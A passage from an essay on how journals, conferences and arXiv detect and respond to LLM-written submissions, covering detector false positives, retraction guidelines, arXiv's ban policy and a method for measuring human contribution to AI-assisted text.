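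In another case, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) was about to publish the proceedings of a conference run by another organisation when Morressier's software indicated that a substantial number of accepted papers contained more than 30% AI-generated text. The organisers asked for every paper to be checked again with Turnitin, and eventually removed some papers and required disclosure statements for others. ACM had little time to investigate, and Talbot reports no finding about which tool was right, so it is unclear whether any authors lost a publication unfairly. ACM was to choose one standard tool and run it before acceptance in future, which would at least stop people from switching tools after seeing a result.

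In 2026, one NeurIPS track rejected 178 of its roughly 970 submissions after Pangram flagged them. About one of those rejections was a mistake if Pangram wrongly flags one human text in 1,000, and about eight were if it wrongly flags one in 100.

Asking the writer worked better in a case about peer reviews. A reviewer for an ACM conference had submitted more than 20 reviews in a similar format, one of which criticised a statistical analysis that wasn't in the paper. The reviewer, a student, said they had used ChatGPT to check and improve reviews they had written over several weeks. ACM's ethics committee found that this broke no policy. The review that criticised the nonexistent analysis was still bad, and the organisers could have rejected it for that without asking who wrote it.

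arXiv acts only on evidence from the top of the ranking. In May 2026 Dietterich announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked LLM output, and the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references or leftover comments from the LLM. Moderators follow a formal process before imposing a ban, and afterwards the author must publish through a reputable peer-reviewed venue before returning to arXiv. Research integrity specialists welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The high threshold protects careful authors from a detector's mistakes. It also means that someone who has an LLM draft every paper and then checks the references runs little risk.

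Journals can correct or retract a paper after publication, and Cabanac's list has led to both, according to Desaire and colleagues. They point out that the authors, reviewers and editor had all missed phrases that any attentive reader should notice. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE's updated guidelines name undisclosed involvement of AI as a form of misrepresentation for which journals should retract. The Royal Society warns authors that it may retract papers for this reason. The publisher MDPI's *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026) describes breaches linked to generative AI as a new element in the retractions of 2025.

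When the concerns are credible but the evidence is inconclusive, COPE has a milder remedy called an expression of concern, which a journal attaches to the paper to warn readers. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists the criteria. A detector's flag on a published introduction with sound references probably doesn't justify even this, because the notice would damage the authors' reputations and they would have no way to clear themselves.

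### Does origin matter if the content is sound?

Several people who make or study rules on AI use think that origin matters less than editors tend to assume. Zhang (2026), in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, writes for Elsevier that the important question is whether authors use AI responsibly. Desaire and colleagues suggest that journals consider dropping disclosure for LLM editing, since authors answer for the content anyway. The scientist Prachee Avasthi (2026) argues that work done with AI tools is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. Her blog post opens by disclosing that Claude organised her complaints into a draft, which she then disputed and revised. A detector might well flag the post, even though the opinions in it are plainly Avasthi's.

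Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, turn this idea into a measurement. Their example is a reviewer who finds specific flaws in a paper and asks an LLM to expand the notes into a full review. Most of the words are the LLM's, but the useful part is the reviewer's. To measure such a contribution, they start from the finished document and a short description of the task, and proceed as follows:

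1. An LLM extracts the document's content, for instance as a list of separate claims.
2. An LLM rebuilds the document from that list, and the method measures how surprising the result is to a model that knows only the task.
3. The method does the same with a reference document that the LLM wrote from the task description alone.
4. If the rebuilt versions of the first document are more surprising, the method removes some of the claims and repeats the comparison until the difference disappears.

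The score is 1 minus the share of the content left when the difference disappears. If a document yields 20 claims and the difference disappears when five remain, the score is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. If an LLM could produce the content from the task description alone, nothing would need to be removed and the score would be 0.

Sharma and colleagues tested the method on news articles, peer reviews and argumentative essays. It separated documents built on human ideas from those an LLM wrote from a generic prompt, and paraphrasing or translation changed the scores little. Introductions would probably be harder because much of their content is public knowledge that an LLM already has, so an honest introduction to a familiar topic could get a low score. A high score also doesn't show that the content is true, because a false claim can be as hard for a model to predict as a new finding.

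The main argument for caring whether an LLM drafted an introduction is that editors can't check everything in a paper. A reader who finds an LLM's instruction to insert real data can reasonably wonder what else the authors didn't read. arXiv takes this view and may question the reliability of the whole paper when it finds such evidence.

Volume is another reason. arXiv explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) that there used to be a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and that AI has put that limit in doubt. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they produced almost 9,000 support tickets. It now limits each author to two new papers a month, however they write them. One journal editor at Talbot's meeting had rejected the same AI-generated submission nearly 30 times. Staff can't verify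 every gap and citation at this volume, so evidence that nobody checked an LLM's output helps them decide where to look first.

Anyone who says "if the content is sound" is therefore assuming that someone has already checked it. Once an editor has confirmed the references, the gap and the promised results, they learn little more about the introduction's reliability from knowing who wrote the sentences. The authors' honesty about using an LLM still matters, because an editor has to take their word for most of what happened in the study, and a false answer gives the editor a reason to doubt the rest.
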